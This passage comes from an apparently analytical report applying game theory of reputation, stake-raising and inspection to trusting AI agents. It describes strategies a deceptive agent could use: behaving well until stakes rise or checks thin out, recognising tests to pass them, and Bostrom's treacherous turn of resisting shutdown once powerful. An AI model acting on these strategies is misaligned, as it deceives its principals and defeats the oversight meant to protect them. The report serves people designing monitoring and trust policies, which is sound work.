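| Close to 0 | Close to 1.40 |

The formula depends on how little the least tempted conceivable developer would give up by keeping its promises, not on how likely such a developer is. If the agent is patient enough, a remote possibility that it is this type benefits it as much as a strong one. News that some developers give up little by behaving well would therefore help the others to cheat more profitably, if customers could not tell them apart.

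To get these payoffs, an agent has to use its reputation many times without using it up. In the equilibria Pei constructs, buyers trust the seller at first, and both types sometimes cheat, the more tempted type more often. The seller's reputation improves with each honest sale and worsens with each betrayal. When buyers are almost certain that they face the less tempted type, the more tempted type always cheats and then starts to rebuild its reputation. A seller that cheats too often moves sooner into a final phase, where it earns less and buyers learn nothing more about it. In that phase, buyers either refuse to buy or are treated honestly.

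Pei shows that, in the equilibria best for the agent, the most tempted type honours trust in at most 80% of the periods when principals trust it over the long run, the least tempted type in at least 80%, and any type in between in almost exactly 80%. A principal that trusts an in-between type in all of those periods gets an average of 0, the same as if it had never dealt with the agent. The most tempted type may leave the principal worse off than that, and only the least tempted type can leave it with a gain.

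The agent can do this because it can infer from the myopic rule exactly how much betrayal principals will tolerate. A principal that insisted on good behavior 95% of the time would get an average of 0.75 from an agent that met the demand. But it would have to turn down agents that behave well 85% of the time, even though trusting them is worth 0.25, and it would not do so unless it could commit to that in advance.

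These are the best equilibria for the agent, and nothing ensures the parties will reach one. Pei shows that the results still hold for a single buyer who cares a little about the future, but does not show this for a buyer as patient as a government might be.

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment that gives some idea of what people do in practice. Buyers and sellers each had 35 and could trade over 30 rounds. If the buyer paid and the seller shipped, both ended with 50. If the seller kept the money and the goods, the seller ended with 70 and the buyer with nothing. So buying was worthwhile when the chance of shipment was above 70%.

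| Market | How often buyers bought | How often sellers shipped after a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, with no information about the past | 37% | 39% |
| Strangers, with feedback on the seller's past conduct | 56% | 73% |
| The same partners throughout | 83% | 87% |

Feedback nearly doubled the rate of honest conduct, to just above the level at which buying is profitable. A working reputation system can therefore leave buyers with very little of the gain. This result does not confirm Pei's prediction, because an average over many sellers can hide large differences between them and the experiment had a known last round.

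Repeated dealings with the same partner did much better than the feedback market. Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference to who benefits when a buyer takes a chance on a seller. In the feedback market, the resulting information helps later buyers, so buyers take too few chances. A buyer with a fixed partner can use the information in later dealings with that seller.

### Why reputations fade

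If an agent can fail involuntarily, a good reputation partly protects it from the consequences of betrayal. In the Bayesian example, five successes let the agent betray twice without losing trust.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that reputations of this kind do not last. In its model, a long-lived agent is either committed to a certain way of behaving or free to choose, and principals see only noisy signals of what it does. If a free agent would not choose the committed behaviour in a single play, principals dealing with a free agent eventually learn that it is free.

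In a simplified version of the argument, a free agent's conduct depends only on its reputation. If the free agent always behaved as well as a committed one, its results would carry no information about its type, so principals would ignore them and it would have no reason to behave well. It must therefore cheat at least some of the time. Each lapse does almost no harm to a strong reputation, but the lapses continue, and a long enough record of them proves that the agent is not committed.

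This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which later work extended to noisy signals. The guarantee concerns the agent's average payoff from the start, and for any given discount factor the early periods dominate that average. An agent can therefore do very well for a long time and still eventually lose its reputation. The timing of a principal's arrival matters to that principal, however, and Cripps and colleagues observe that short-lived players may have definite preferences about their place in the queue.

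The proof assumes that any result can follow from any conduct, so cutting corners sometimes does no visible harm. This assumption is realistic for safety work, but not for the running example, where betrayal is always visible. The proof also assumes that principals get signals about the agent's conduct whether or not they trust it.

A reputation can last if principals never become completely sure whom they are dealing with. Wolitzky reports that Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson found that a small constant chance of replacing the agent with a new one is enough. The earlier payoff guarantee then applies at any date, with the initial belief that the agent is honest multiplied by the chance of replacement. If one in ten agents is honest and there is a 10% chance of replacement each period, the agent always has at least the guarantee that comes with an initial belief of 1%.

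Reputation can fail to motivate effort if an agent is replaced too often or too rarely. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a competent firm makes an effort to distinguish itself from inept ones. If the firm is never replaced, a long run of good results makes its reputation so secure that it can stop trying, and in the simplest kind of equilibrium this undermines effort from the beginning. If it is replaced every period, customers cannot learn about the present firm from past results, so effort brings no reward. Effort is possible at intermediate rates of replacement if it costs the firm little enough. A developer that replaces its model every few weeks, with little in common between versions, may be too close to the second extreme for customers' opinion of any one model to motivate good behavior.

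The kind of news that reaches principals also affects when an agent makes an effort. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn only from breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing because it has a lot to lose. A firm with a poor reputation stops, and after a breakdown it never starts again. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, the firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high. Incident reports resemble news of breakdowns, so they would do most to keep well-regarded developers careful and least to improve those that customers already distrust.

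### When wanting to look good does harm

In the cases so far, concern for reputation has made agents behave better, even if not forever. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, built a model in which it makes them behave worse and destroys all the gains from trust.

A car owner decides whether to hire a mechanic, who then finds out whether the car needs a tune-up or a new engine, which are equally likely. A good mechanic wants the right repair as much as the owner does, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later owners see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

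In a numerical example, the right repair is worth 1 to both the owner and the good mechanic, the wrong one is worth −4, and owners initially see a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. A good mechanic who always makes the right repair replaces half the engines, so every engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Owners will hire as long as the probability of a bad mechanic is at most 40%. After six engine replacements in a row, that probability is 39%, and a seventh would raise it to 56%.

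Suppose a good mechanic has replaced six engines in a row and the next car needs one too. Replacing it is worth 1 today, but nobody would hire the mechanic again. An unnecessary tune-up is worth -4 today but proves that the mechanic is good, since a bad one never does tune-ups. If owners then always hire the mechanic, the future work is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The tune-up is therefore worth 5 in total, so the good mechanic does it instead of replacing the engine.

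The seventh owner can work this out. A mechanic who does tune-ups regardless of what the car needs is wrong half the time, as is one who always replaces engines, so hiring either gives the owner an average payoff of −1.5. Owners therefore refuse to hire a mechanic with six replacements in a row. Since a sixth replacement would end the mechanic's business, a good mechanic with five also does a tune-up regardless, and owners refuse at five as well. The same reasoning extends back to the first owner, so nobody ever hires a mechanic, even though 99% of them are good and want exactly what the owner wants.

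This argument assumes that owners always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, owners may hire the mechanic occasionally, but the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches 0 as the mechanic becomes more patient, even though patience usually makes reputation work better.

In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify two main conditions that the problem requires. Principals must be free to refuse to deal with the agent, and anything the agent could do to attract them must risk looking like the work of a bad agent. The ordinary trust game meets only the first condition, because honouring trust never looks like betrayal. Both could hold for an AI coding agent if customers feared agents that delete data too readily and could not tell when a deletion was the right repair. A well-intentioned agent, or the developer that trains it, would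 then have reason to avoid deletions that the customer needs.

Adding a few mechanics who always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation, does not solve the problem. The good mechanic still wants to be seen doing a tune-up. Ely and colleagues find that when incorruptible and bad mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones must be far more common than the bad ones to solve it. In the example, owners will certainly hire if more than 60% of mechanics are incorruptible. A more direct remedy is to let later owners see what was wrong with the car.

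Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable in models where all parties have long-run objectives. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, use a different game to show that a long-term principal is not always safe. In their game, a principal pays each period to give an expert a chance to carry out a project. A good expert sometimes has a sound idea, sometimes a risky one that loses money on average, and sometimes nothing. A bad expert never has a useful idea, so a single success proves that an expert is good. Both types of expert want to keep their position as long as possible.

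A good expert who has not yet had a success is tempted to try risky ideas, because a lucky one would prove that the expert is good. Deb and colleagues prove that if the principal would lose by employing an expert who gave in to that temptation every time, the principal never employs the expert, even if it is almost certain that the expert is good and however patient the expert is. The result assumes that the relationship does not end completely as soon as the expert proves to be good.

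Dropping that assumption solves the problem. If both sides expect the relationship to end once the expert has proved to be good, the expert gains nothing by proving it and has no reason to gamble on risky ideas. Deb and colleagues use this to defend term limits for politicians. The limits can improve policy because they force out even politicians who have proved to be good and whom voters would rather keep.

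## Choosing how much to entrust at a time

So far, this report has assumed that every act of trust puts the same amount at risk. In practice, the stake usually grows. For example, a customer might let a coding agent edit test files and later give it access to the live database. The agent gains more from betrayal when the stake is larger, but it may not lose any more future trust. A good record on small jobs can therefore be very weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a large one.

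### The largest safe one-off stake

Suppose one job is s times the usual size, and so is every payoff. The principal gains s or loses 4s, and the agent gets s by honouring trust or 3s by betraying it. The trust threshold is still 0.8, because the principal's gain and loss have grown by the same factor. But q changes, so a principal that looks only at the threshold gets no warning.

Betrayal on this job gives the agent an extra 2s. If later jobs are of the usual size, the agent loses only what it would have lost before, which is 5.90 when exclusion is permanent. It honours trust only if 2s is no more than that, so the largest safe stake is

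s = (value of the future trust at risk) / (temptation at the usual stake) = 5.90 / 2 = 2.95.

Even permanent exclusion, the principal's harshest response, protects only jobs up to about three times the usual size. A three-period exclusion, which is just enough for ordinary jobs, protects jobs up to 1.03 times the usual size. With greater patience, represented by a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, permanent exclusion would still protect only jobs up to about eight times the usual size.

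A lasting increase, by contrast, doesn't change the agent's choice. If all later jobs are also ten times as large, future trust is worth ten times as much. The choice depends on how today's stake compares with later ones.

The safe stake is larger if the agent's other customers would also leave over the same failure. Nine others like the first would raise it roughly tenfold. But if the agent can betray all ten at once, its gain also rises tenfold, which cancels the extra protection.

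### The enemy who tells the truth about small things

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a decision maker who must rely on someone whose motives are uncertain. In one version, an adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and the importance of each decision varies at random. The enemy gives accurate advice on minor matters to preserve its credibility for later, and lies when a matter is important enough to justify losing that credibility.

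The running example works the same way. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is honest by nature and a 40% chance that it is an opportunist. Most jobs are of the usual size, but one in twenty is ten times as large, and any failure ends trust for good. On a job of the usual size, an opportunist would gain 2 by betraying but lose far more, so it behaves. The principal's q is therefore 1, and it should trust the agent. On a large job, an opportunist would gain 20 by betraying, while its future is worth only about 11 even if the principal would trust it with every later job. It would therefore betray, so q is 0.6 and the principal should refuse.

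Twenty successful small jobs do not change either estimate, just as the customer learned nothing about the developer's type from six perfect weeks of the twelve-week contract.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) distinguishes two benefits of judging advisers by their past advice. One is discipline, because bad advisers behave better to protect their reputations. The other is sorting, which means telling bad advisers from good ones. The small jobs in this example provide only discipline. To sort agents, a principal needs the bad ones to betray it while the stakes are still low, and they will do that only if they don't expect to gain more by waiting.

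### How fast the stake can rise

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, work out when a bad agent would rather wait before betraying. In their model, the principal sets a stake between 0 and 1 each period, and the agent sees it before choosing. If the agent honours trust, both sides get an amount equal to the stake. If it betrays, the relationship ends, and the agent's gain and the principal's loss are both proportional to the stake. The model does not include involuntary failures.

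Agents differ in X, the amount they would get by betraying at the full stake. At a discount factor of 0.9, being fully trusted forever is worth 10 to an agent. The principal can therefore keep an agent honest if its X is at most 10, as it is for the agent in the running example, whose X is 3. An agent with an X above 10 will betray sooner or later, and the principal can influence only when it does so.

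By betraying now, a bad agent gets X times the current stake. By waiting one period, it gets the current stake plus 0.9 × X times the next one. It betrays now only if

next stake / current stake ≤ (X − 1) / (0.9X).

| What the agent gets by betraying at full stake | Fastest growth at which it still betrays now | Periods for the stake to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9% per period | 38 |
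| 15 | 3.7% | 19 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 13 |
| 30 | 7.4% | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 7 |

If the stake is about to rise by more than 11%, no agent betrays now, however tempted it is. A principal that gives an agent a month of trivial tasks and then full access therefore learns almost nothing from the month, at least if the agent could see the promotion coming. This threshold rises to 17% if 5% of honest work fails and any failure ends trust for good, because an agent that waits may lose its position by accident.

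The most tempted agents leave first. Those that remain are harder to expose, so the stake has to rise by smaller percentages over time until the last bad agents have gone. Most people would do the reverse and move faster as their confidence grows.

The starting stake depends on how likely the agent is to be good. Hua and Watson's equations imply that, when periods are very short, the principal should start with p^(1 + rL) of the full stake, where p is the probability that the agent is good and r is the discount rate. With an L of 4 and a discount rate of 10%, the exponent is 1.4. The last column below also assumes that bad agents' values of X are spread evenly between 12 and 30.

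| Probability that the agent is good | Starting stake, as a share of the full stake | Periods until the full stake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 3 |
| 50% | 38% | 24 |
| 33% | 21% | 39 |
| 10% | 4% | 95 |

The principal benefits from starting with some positive stake, however pessimistic it is about the agent. If it could choose only between full trust and none, it would have to turn every agent away once good agents became rare enough. At each point, the relationship is worth as much to the principal as one with a perfectly reliable agent in which the stake never rises above its current level.

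Venture capital works somewhat like this. Hua and Watson cite studies of investors who release money to start-ups in stages, and their model predicts that investors will start with less when the entrepreneur is harder to judge. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, in which people who knew little about their partners' motives built trust when they could start with small stakes and raise them gradually.

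### The temptation to skip ahead

A slow schedule is hard to keep to. Suppose the plan is to raise the stake over 30 periods, and every bad agent is expected to betray in the first. An agent that behaves in period 1 has then proved itself good, so both sides would gain by going straight to the full stake in period 2. But a bad agent that foresees this will behave in period 1 and betray in period 2.

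The opposite plan, in which every bad agent waits until the full stake in period 30 to misbehave, also fails because the principal will want to stay at period 29's level, where everyone still behaves.

Hua and Watson look for schedules that the principal would never want to speed up or stall, assuming it can dictate such changes. As periods become shorter, only the gradual schedule described above still meets this condition. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) had reached a similar result for two partners who are each unsure of the other. Without renegotiation, sorting can be much quicker. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the best equilibria for such partners, the types separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

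Who controls the pace also matters. If the agent could dictate changes to the schedule, the stake would start higher, and Hua and Watson calculate that the principal's expected gain would be zero until all the bad agents had betrayed. A customer whose supplier switches on new permissions by default is closer to this case than to the one in the table.

Some schedules aim to keep bad agents behaving well rather than expose them early. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an adviser who, over a fixed number of periods, advises a decision maker who may be secretly biased. If the larger stakes come later, a biased decision maker has reason to act fairly at first, and the adviser can keep giving accurate advice. The greater the possible bias, the smaller the first stake should be and the faster stakes should grow. Hua and Watson's schedule instead grows more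 slowly when the principal is more suspicious, because it is meant to make bad agents reveal themselves. The drawback of the adviser's schedule is that the largest stake comes last, when nothing restrains a biased party. That may be acceptable for slightly slanted decisions, but in the trust game it means losing four times the gain on the largest job.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, describes the extreme case. Researchers test an AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. It behaves well, and better as it becomes more intelligent, which fits years of experience in which smarter machines had fewer accidents. The researchers release it, and once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to pursue its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

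Hua and Watson's game also ends with a betrayal, but the principal keeps everything it had not yet put at risk. A treacherous turn may leave the principal with nothing. In that case, L includes the principal's whole future, and the trust threshold is so close to 1 that no practical record could meet it.

The sorting also fails, because it relies on a bad agent getting a proportionate gain from a small betrayal and being impatient enough to take it. An AI whose goal requires great power may gain nothing from misusing a test account. And if the AI is very patient, the stake can grow only very slowly. At a discount factor of 0.999, the stake could rise by at most 0.1% per period, so doubling it would take nearly 700 periods.

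The principal may not control the stake either. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that past a certain level of capability, an agent can take what it wants by force and resist being shut down. An upgrade meant to improve the AI's work could then raise the stake without anyone deciding to entrust the AI with more.

Some of Bostrom's variants break further assumptions. An AI told to make its sponsor happy might sincerely please the sponsor for years, then face a new temptation when it becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Another AI might not mind being switched off if it expected its successor to have similar goals, so exclusion would not penalize it. It could even fail in a way that reassured engineers, so that they would trust the next system more.

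Danaher, a legal scholar, compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that people cannot conclude from seemingly pointless suffering that God has no reason for it. The worry is that if a treacherous AI would also behave well, no behaviour could ever count as evidence of safety. This is a real problem for the argument, but the safe-stake calculation limits it. An enemy waiting for a large prize will do small jobs properly, so its record on small jobs is good evidence about the next small job. The record fails as evidence only when the prize is large enough, and the principal then needs something else, such as evidence from examining the system's internal workings, or a deal under which the AI gains more by revealing itself than by waiting.

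### Many steps and bounded stakes

One could object that in most AI deployments, the work comes in many steps, each step can do only limited damage, and the customer can stop after a bad one. Where that is true, the ordinary trust game applies, and dividing the work makes it safer. A single job ten times the usual size is far above the limit of 2.95, but ten ordinary jobs in a row are each below it, provided that the principal sees each result before starting the next job and that there will be more work after the tenth.

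The first of those conditions is hard to meet. Suppose any failure leads to permanent exclusion, but only after three periods of work, because nobody checks sooner. An agent that betrays the principal throughout gets 3 in each period, worth 8.1 in total, while one that always honours trust gets about 7.5, so betrayal gets the agent more even at the usual stake. The relevant stake is everything the agent can take before someone notices, and many small steps in quick succession can add up to one large one.

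A small task can still put a lot at risk, as Lemkin and PocketOS found when their agents reached live databases. Permissions granted for one step tend to stay in place for later ones, so the amount at risk grows without anyone deciding to raise it.

Copies of the same model may also fail together, because they may share a flaw or a goal that shows itself under the same conditions. If a thousand customers each risk one unit, they may think of their risks as separate, but all the copies could fail in the same week. Each customer still risks only one unit, but the developer, or a government responsible for the whole market, risks a thousand.

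So the reply is right about deployments built to limit the stakes, with narrow permissions, backups the agent cannot reach, and results that come to light quickly. It describes AI deployments in general much less well, and it does not cover a system that can remove those limits.

### A procedure for raising the stake

1. Add up what the agent could damage or take before anyone would notice, including through access left over from earlier jobs. Express this as a multiple of an ordinary job.

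2. Work out the largest safe stake from the exclusion that would really follow a betrayal. A customer who knows that he would be back within three periods should use 1.03, not 2.95.

3. If the job is within that limit, the agent's record on similar jobs is useful evidence. If it is above the limit, ignore successes on small jobs and ask how likely the agent is to behave well with nothing to restrain it. In the running example that probability has to be at least 0.8. Otherwise, divide the job or turn it down.

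4. When the aim is to learn about a new agent, start with a stake that the principal can afford to lose and raise it by a few percent per period. Count only periods in which the agent had a real opportunity to gain from betrayal and the principal would have seen the result.

5. After any change that gives the agent new abilities or access, calculate the stake again before the next job, even if the task is the same.

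Keeping the schedule secret helps with the fourth step, because an agent that doesn't expect a promotion has less reason to wait for one. Secrecy gives no protection on the large job itself, because by then the agent can see what it has been given.

The clearest sign that an agent is being entrusted with more than its record supports is a job several times larger than any it has done before, justified by how many small ones went well. A perfect record is also less reassuring than it looks if the agent never had anything to gain by misbehaving. The risk can also grow while the size of the job stays the same. If a developer is about to lose most of its customers, being trusted in the future is worth less to it, so a job that was safe to give it last month may no longer be safe.

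## Choosing how much to check the agent

A smaller stake limits what the principal can lose. Checking the agent's work can limit the loss too, and it gives the principal evidence about the agent. But checks take time and money, so the principal must also decide how often to check.

Some theorists define trust by that second decision. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a shortcut that saves people from working out everything that might go wrong. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) model this idea in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. In their model, one party trusts another once it has seen enough good conduct to switch from checking every time to checking occasionally. An observer can measure this kind of trust by counting checks, without knowing what either party thinks.

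A principal that checks less often saves money. It also misses some accidental failures, so it excludes fewer honest agents. If an honest agent's failures come to light only through checks, checking a quarter of the time reveals a failure in about 1% of periods instead of 5%. But an agent can behave well until checks become less frequent and then start to betray. Perret and colleagues include a strategy that does this.

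### Users who check and developers who cut corners

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use the same definition in a game between users and AI developers. A developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and keeps to that choice for all ten rounds. Users have five strategies:

- Some always adopt the product and never check it.
- Some never adopt it.
- Tit-for-tat users adopt it in the first round and check every round. After that, they adopt it only if the developer behaved well the round before.
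- "TUA" users start with tit for tat but become trusting. After three safe rounds in a row, they keep adopting the product and check only a quarter of the time.
- "DtG" users start with tit for tat but become distrustful. After three unsafe rounds in a row, they stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

TUA and DtG users go back to tit for tat if a check shows that the developer's conduct has changed.

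In the main numerical example, a safe product gives the user a payoff of 4 per round, and an unsafe one gives −0.8. The developer gains 4 whenever someone adopts its product, and making the product safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. Each check reduces the user's payoff by ε, and a developer with an unsafe product incurs a penalty v when someone adopts it. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

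| User's strategy | User, safe product | Developer, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 4 − v |
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 4 − ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − ε | (4 − v)/10 |
| TUA | 4 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − ε | (4 − v)/10 |
| DtG | 4 − ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − 0.475ε | (4 − v)/10 |

Users and developers gradually copy whichever strategies earn more in their own group. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last:

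| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products harm their users |
| Everybody adopts, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products still benefit their users, and the penalty is less than the cost of safety |
| Everybody adopts, and products are safe | The penalty is more than the cost of safety |

The cost of checking appears in none of these conditions. It affects which outcome the market moves towards and how quickly.

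### What users can enforce without a penalty

A principal that cannot punish is in the position of these users when v is zero. The last outcome in the table is then unstable, but users who check still have some power. Against a user who always adopts, a developer earns 4 with an unsafe product and 3.5 with a safe one. Against a user who checks, an unsafe product earns only 0.4, because the user leaves after one round. If all users adopt the product at first, safety therefore pays when

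share of users who check > c / [b × (1 − 1/r)],

where c is the cost of safety, b is the developer's income per round and r is the number of rounds. Here the share is 0.5/3.6, or 14%, so a small careful minority protects everyone else. The required share depends heavily on the temptation. With the running example's payoffs, where honest work earns the agent 1 and betrayal earns it 3, the share would be 74%.

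The minority of users who check is hard to maintain. When every product is safe, a TUA user gets 0.475ε less per round than a user who never checks. Users copy the more successful strategy, so the share who check shrinks until it falls below 14%, at which point unsafe products become profitable.

Checking may then recover if its cost is low. At a cost of 0.1, TUA does better than always adopting once about 7% of products are unsafe. At a cost of 0.5, it does better only if more than half are unsafe. Above a cost of 0.72, TUA never does better, and users facing unsafe products can only leave.

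Bashir and colleagues' simulations follow this pattern. They set the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.1, developers quickly became safe. When it cost 0.5, the market swung back and forth between safe and unsafe products, and when it cost 1, most users eventually left. Even when a check costs 0.1, safety is unlikely to be permanent, because users who don't check still earn slightly more than those who do.

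Users who check provide a public good, since they put in the effort and everyone benefits from the safer products. Hila (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* about people who accept AI output unchecked. Each may be acting sensibly, but together they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma that lowers shared standards of evidence.

### How often to check

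Unlike the developers in this model, real developers can wait to betray the principal until checks become less frequent. To deter them, the principal must keep checking often enough that betrayal is never worth the risk.

Suppose that betrayal in the running example stays hidden unless the principal checks, and that there are no accidents. If a discovered betrayal ends trust for good, the agent risks future work worth 9 for an extra 2 today. It behaves if the chance of a check is at least 2/9, or about 22%. If discovery leads to only three periods of exclusion, the agent risks 2.44, and the principal must check at least 82% of the time. With two periods, the agent risks only 1.71, so even constant checking would not deter it.

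A myopic principal would not keep up these checks. If they work, the agent always behaves, so each check uses resources without finding any misconduct. The principal then stops checking, and the agent no longer has a reason to behave.

This problem is less severe if the principal can check before it trusts. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a principal that can spend resources to simulate an AI agent and learn what the agent will do this time. The paper assumes that the agent cannot find out about the simulation or cannot react to it. A check can then prevent a loss, so even a myopic principal has a reason to spend resources on it.

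In the running example, suppose such a check reduces the principal's payoff by 0.25. It saves the principal 4 whenever the agent was going to betray, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of betrayal is at least 0.25/4, or about 6%. The agent gets 1 by behaving and 3 by betraying a principal that didn't check, so it is indifferent between the two when the principal checks two thirds of the time. In one equilibrium, the principal checks at that rate and the agent betrays about 6% of the time. The principal then gets about 0.69 per period and the agent gets 1, even though neither expects to meet the other again. There is still an equilibrium with no trust.

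In this equilibrium, the agent's temptation determines how often the principal checks, and the cost of checking determines how often the agent betrays. If the cost halves, the betrayal rate falls to about 3%, but the principal still checks two thirds of the time.

A check is much less useful if it shows only how often the agent behaves well, and not what it will do this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such checks cannot help in a simple trust game. In its running example, an agent could honour trust exactly 80% of the time, knowing that a principal that discovered this would still trust it. The principal would gain nothing on average from trusting, and checking uses resources, so it doesn't check, and trust breaks down.

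These checks can help if the principal can also trust the agent partially without the agent knowing. Suppose partial trust halves the principal's gain and cuts its loss to a quarter. The principal then prefers full trust only if q is above about 86%. An agent that wants full trust must meet that higher standard, which leaves the principal with a gain that can justify a check requiring few resources.

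### Which agents to check

The principal can also vary its checks with the agent's reputation. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a long relationship in which everyone can see whether the principal checks, but the agent's conduct is revealed only when the principal does. The agent may be a type that is always honest, and the principal may be a type that always checks. If the principal trusts the agent without checking even once, this proves that the principal is not the type that always checks, but its belief about the agent stays the same because it hasn't seen how the agent behaved.

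A check costs the same whatever the principal believes, but it is worth less when the agent is more likely to be honest, because there is less deception to find or deter. The principal should therefore check when its belief in the agent's honesty is below some cutoff, and trust without checking when it is above. In a simplified version of the model, where a check makes deception less likely for one period only,

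cutoff = 1 − C / [(1 − δ) × B × D].

C is the cost of a check, and δ is the discount factor. B is the agent's gain from deceiving a trusting principal, which in this model equals the principal's gain from honest conduct. D is how much a check lowers the chance of deception in the next period.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a D of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.8 if a check costs 1% of B and 0.6 if it costs 2%. At 5%, the cutoff falls to zero and the principal checks nobody. The range of agents worth checking is wider when checks cost less or the temptation is larger.

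In this version, a total inspection chance of (1 − δ)/δ, or 11%, deters the agent. That is half the 22% above, because the temptation is half as large relative to the future income at risk.

If a check reveals deception, either the relationship ends or the principal must check every period for a fixed time before returning to normal. Lukyanov argues that a suitable period of mandatory checks can produce the same cutoffs as ending the relationship, without any payment between the parties. Unlike exclusion, this probation lets the principal keep getting verified work and learning about the agent, but the principal has to pay for every check. The argument assumes a patient principal, and a myopic one would skip any check that wasn't worth its cost that period.

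The model also predicts that inspections become rarer as clean results accumulate, and that relationships tend to end in clusters after bursts of checking. A sudden rise in detected misconduct may therefore be due only to increased checking.

### Trusting in order to learn

A principal that neither trusts nor checks an agent learns nothing about it. In the Bayesian example, a myopic principal can therefore get stuck at q = 0.73 after a single failure. Yet there is a 46% chance that the agent is reliable, and if it is, the principal gives up a payoff of 1 in every future period.

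A patient principal values trusting an agent partly for what it would learn. Suppose an agent either always honours trust or always betrays it, and one trial shows which. A good agent is worth 1 per round, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9, while the principal loses 4 once if the agent is bad. If p is the probability that the agent is good, a trial is worthwhile when 10p > 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.29. A principal that considers only the current round would need p to be above 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient principal needs p to be above only about 0.04.

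In the Bayesian example, one trial provides less evidence because opportunists behave well half the time and reliable agents sometimes fail. A principal with a discount factor of 0.9 should still keep trusting the agent until q falls to about 0.62. After one failure, the principal expects to lose 0.35 in the next period but to gain about 2.5 in total, because it can stay with the agent if the results are good and leave if they are bad. A second failure in a row lowers q to 0.54, so the principal should stop.

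A trial works only if a bad agent misbehaves during it, and in Hua and Watson's model the agent might instead wait until more is at stake.

Bashir and colleagues' learning simulations suggest that experimenting can help keep developers safe. The simulated users and developers learned from their own results but sometimes chose a strategy at random. When a check reduced a user's payoff by 2, half the value of a safe product, safety collapsed if users and developers chose at random 1% of the time, but 56% of developers stayed safe if they did so 10% of the time.

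### Tests that look like real use

A test that puts nothing at risk does not separate good agents from bad if the bad ones recognise it. They can pass it, as honest agents do, and then betray the principal in real use. The test also gives bad agents no reason to behave well afterwards, because nothing they do later can change the result. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that institutions' tests of AI agents rely on the agents being unable to tell a test from real use, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how often language models can tell the difference.

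Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model an agent that cannot tell whether it is being tested. The principal cannot punish the agent or restrict what it does, but can run several tests before deciding whether to trust it with the real task. The agent knows how the process works, but all the tests look like the real task, and it remembers none of the earlier ones. Game theorists call this lack of memory imperfect recall. The agent therefore has to behave well with the same probability every time.

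Suppose a misaligned agent gets 2 from betraying trust and loses 1 by honouring it, so it would rather have no work than do honest work. The principal has the running example's payoffs, thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is misaligned, and trusts it only if it passes every test. The agent never passes if it always betrays, and if it always behaves, it passes but loses 1 on the real task. If there are N tests and the agent behaves well with probability x on each test and on the real task, it gets x^N × (2 − 3x) on average, which is highest when x is two thirds of N/(N + 1).

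| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test | q for an agent that has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 56% | 5% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% | Above 0.99 |

A single test raises q above the threshold of 0.8. More tests catch nearly all misaligned agents and make those that get through behave better. The principal doesn't need to commit to distrusting agents that fail, because any agent that fails a test must be misaligned, and trusting it would lose the principal money.

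Commitment matters when a misaligned agent has more to gain from being trusted. If betrayal earned it 9 instead of 2, it would accept the real task even if it had to behave well almost 90% of the time. A principal that could commit to a strict policy could hold the agent close to that level, and would gain about 0.5 on average by trusting it. A myopic principal cannot do this, because if the agent behaved well more than 80% of the time, the principal would trust it even after a failed test, and the agent would then have no reason to behave. In equilibrium, the agent behaves well exactly 80% of the time, and the principal gains nothing from trusting it.

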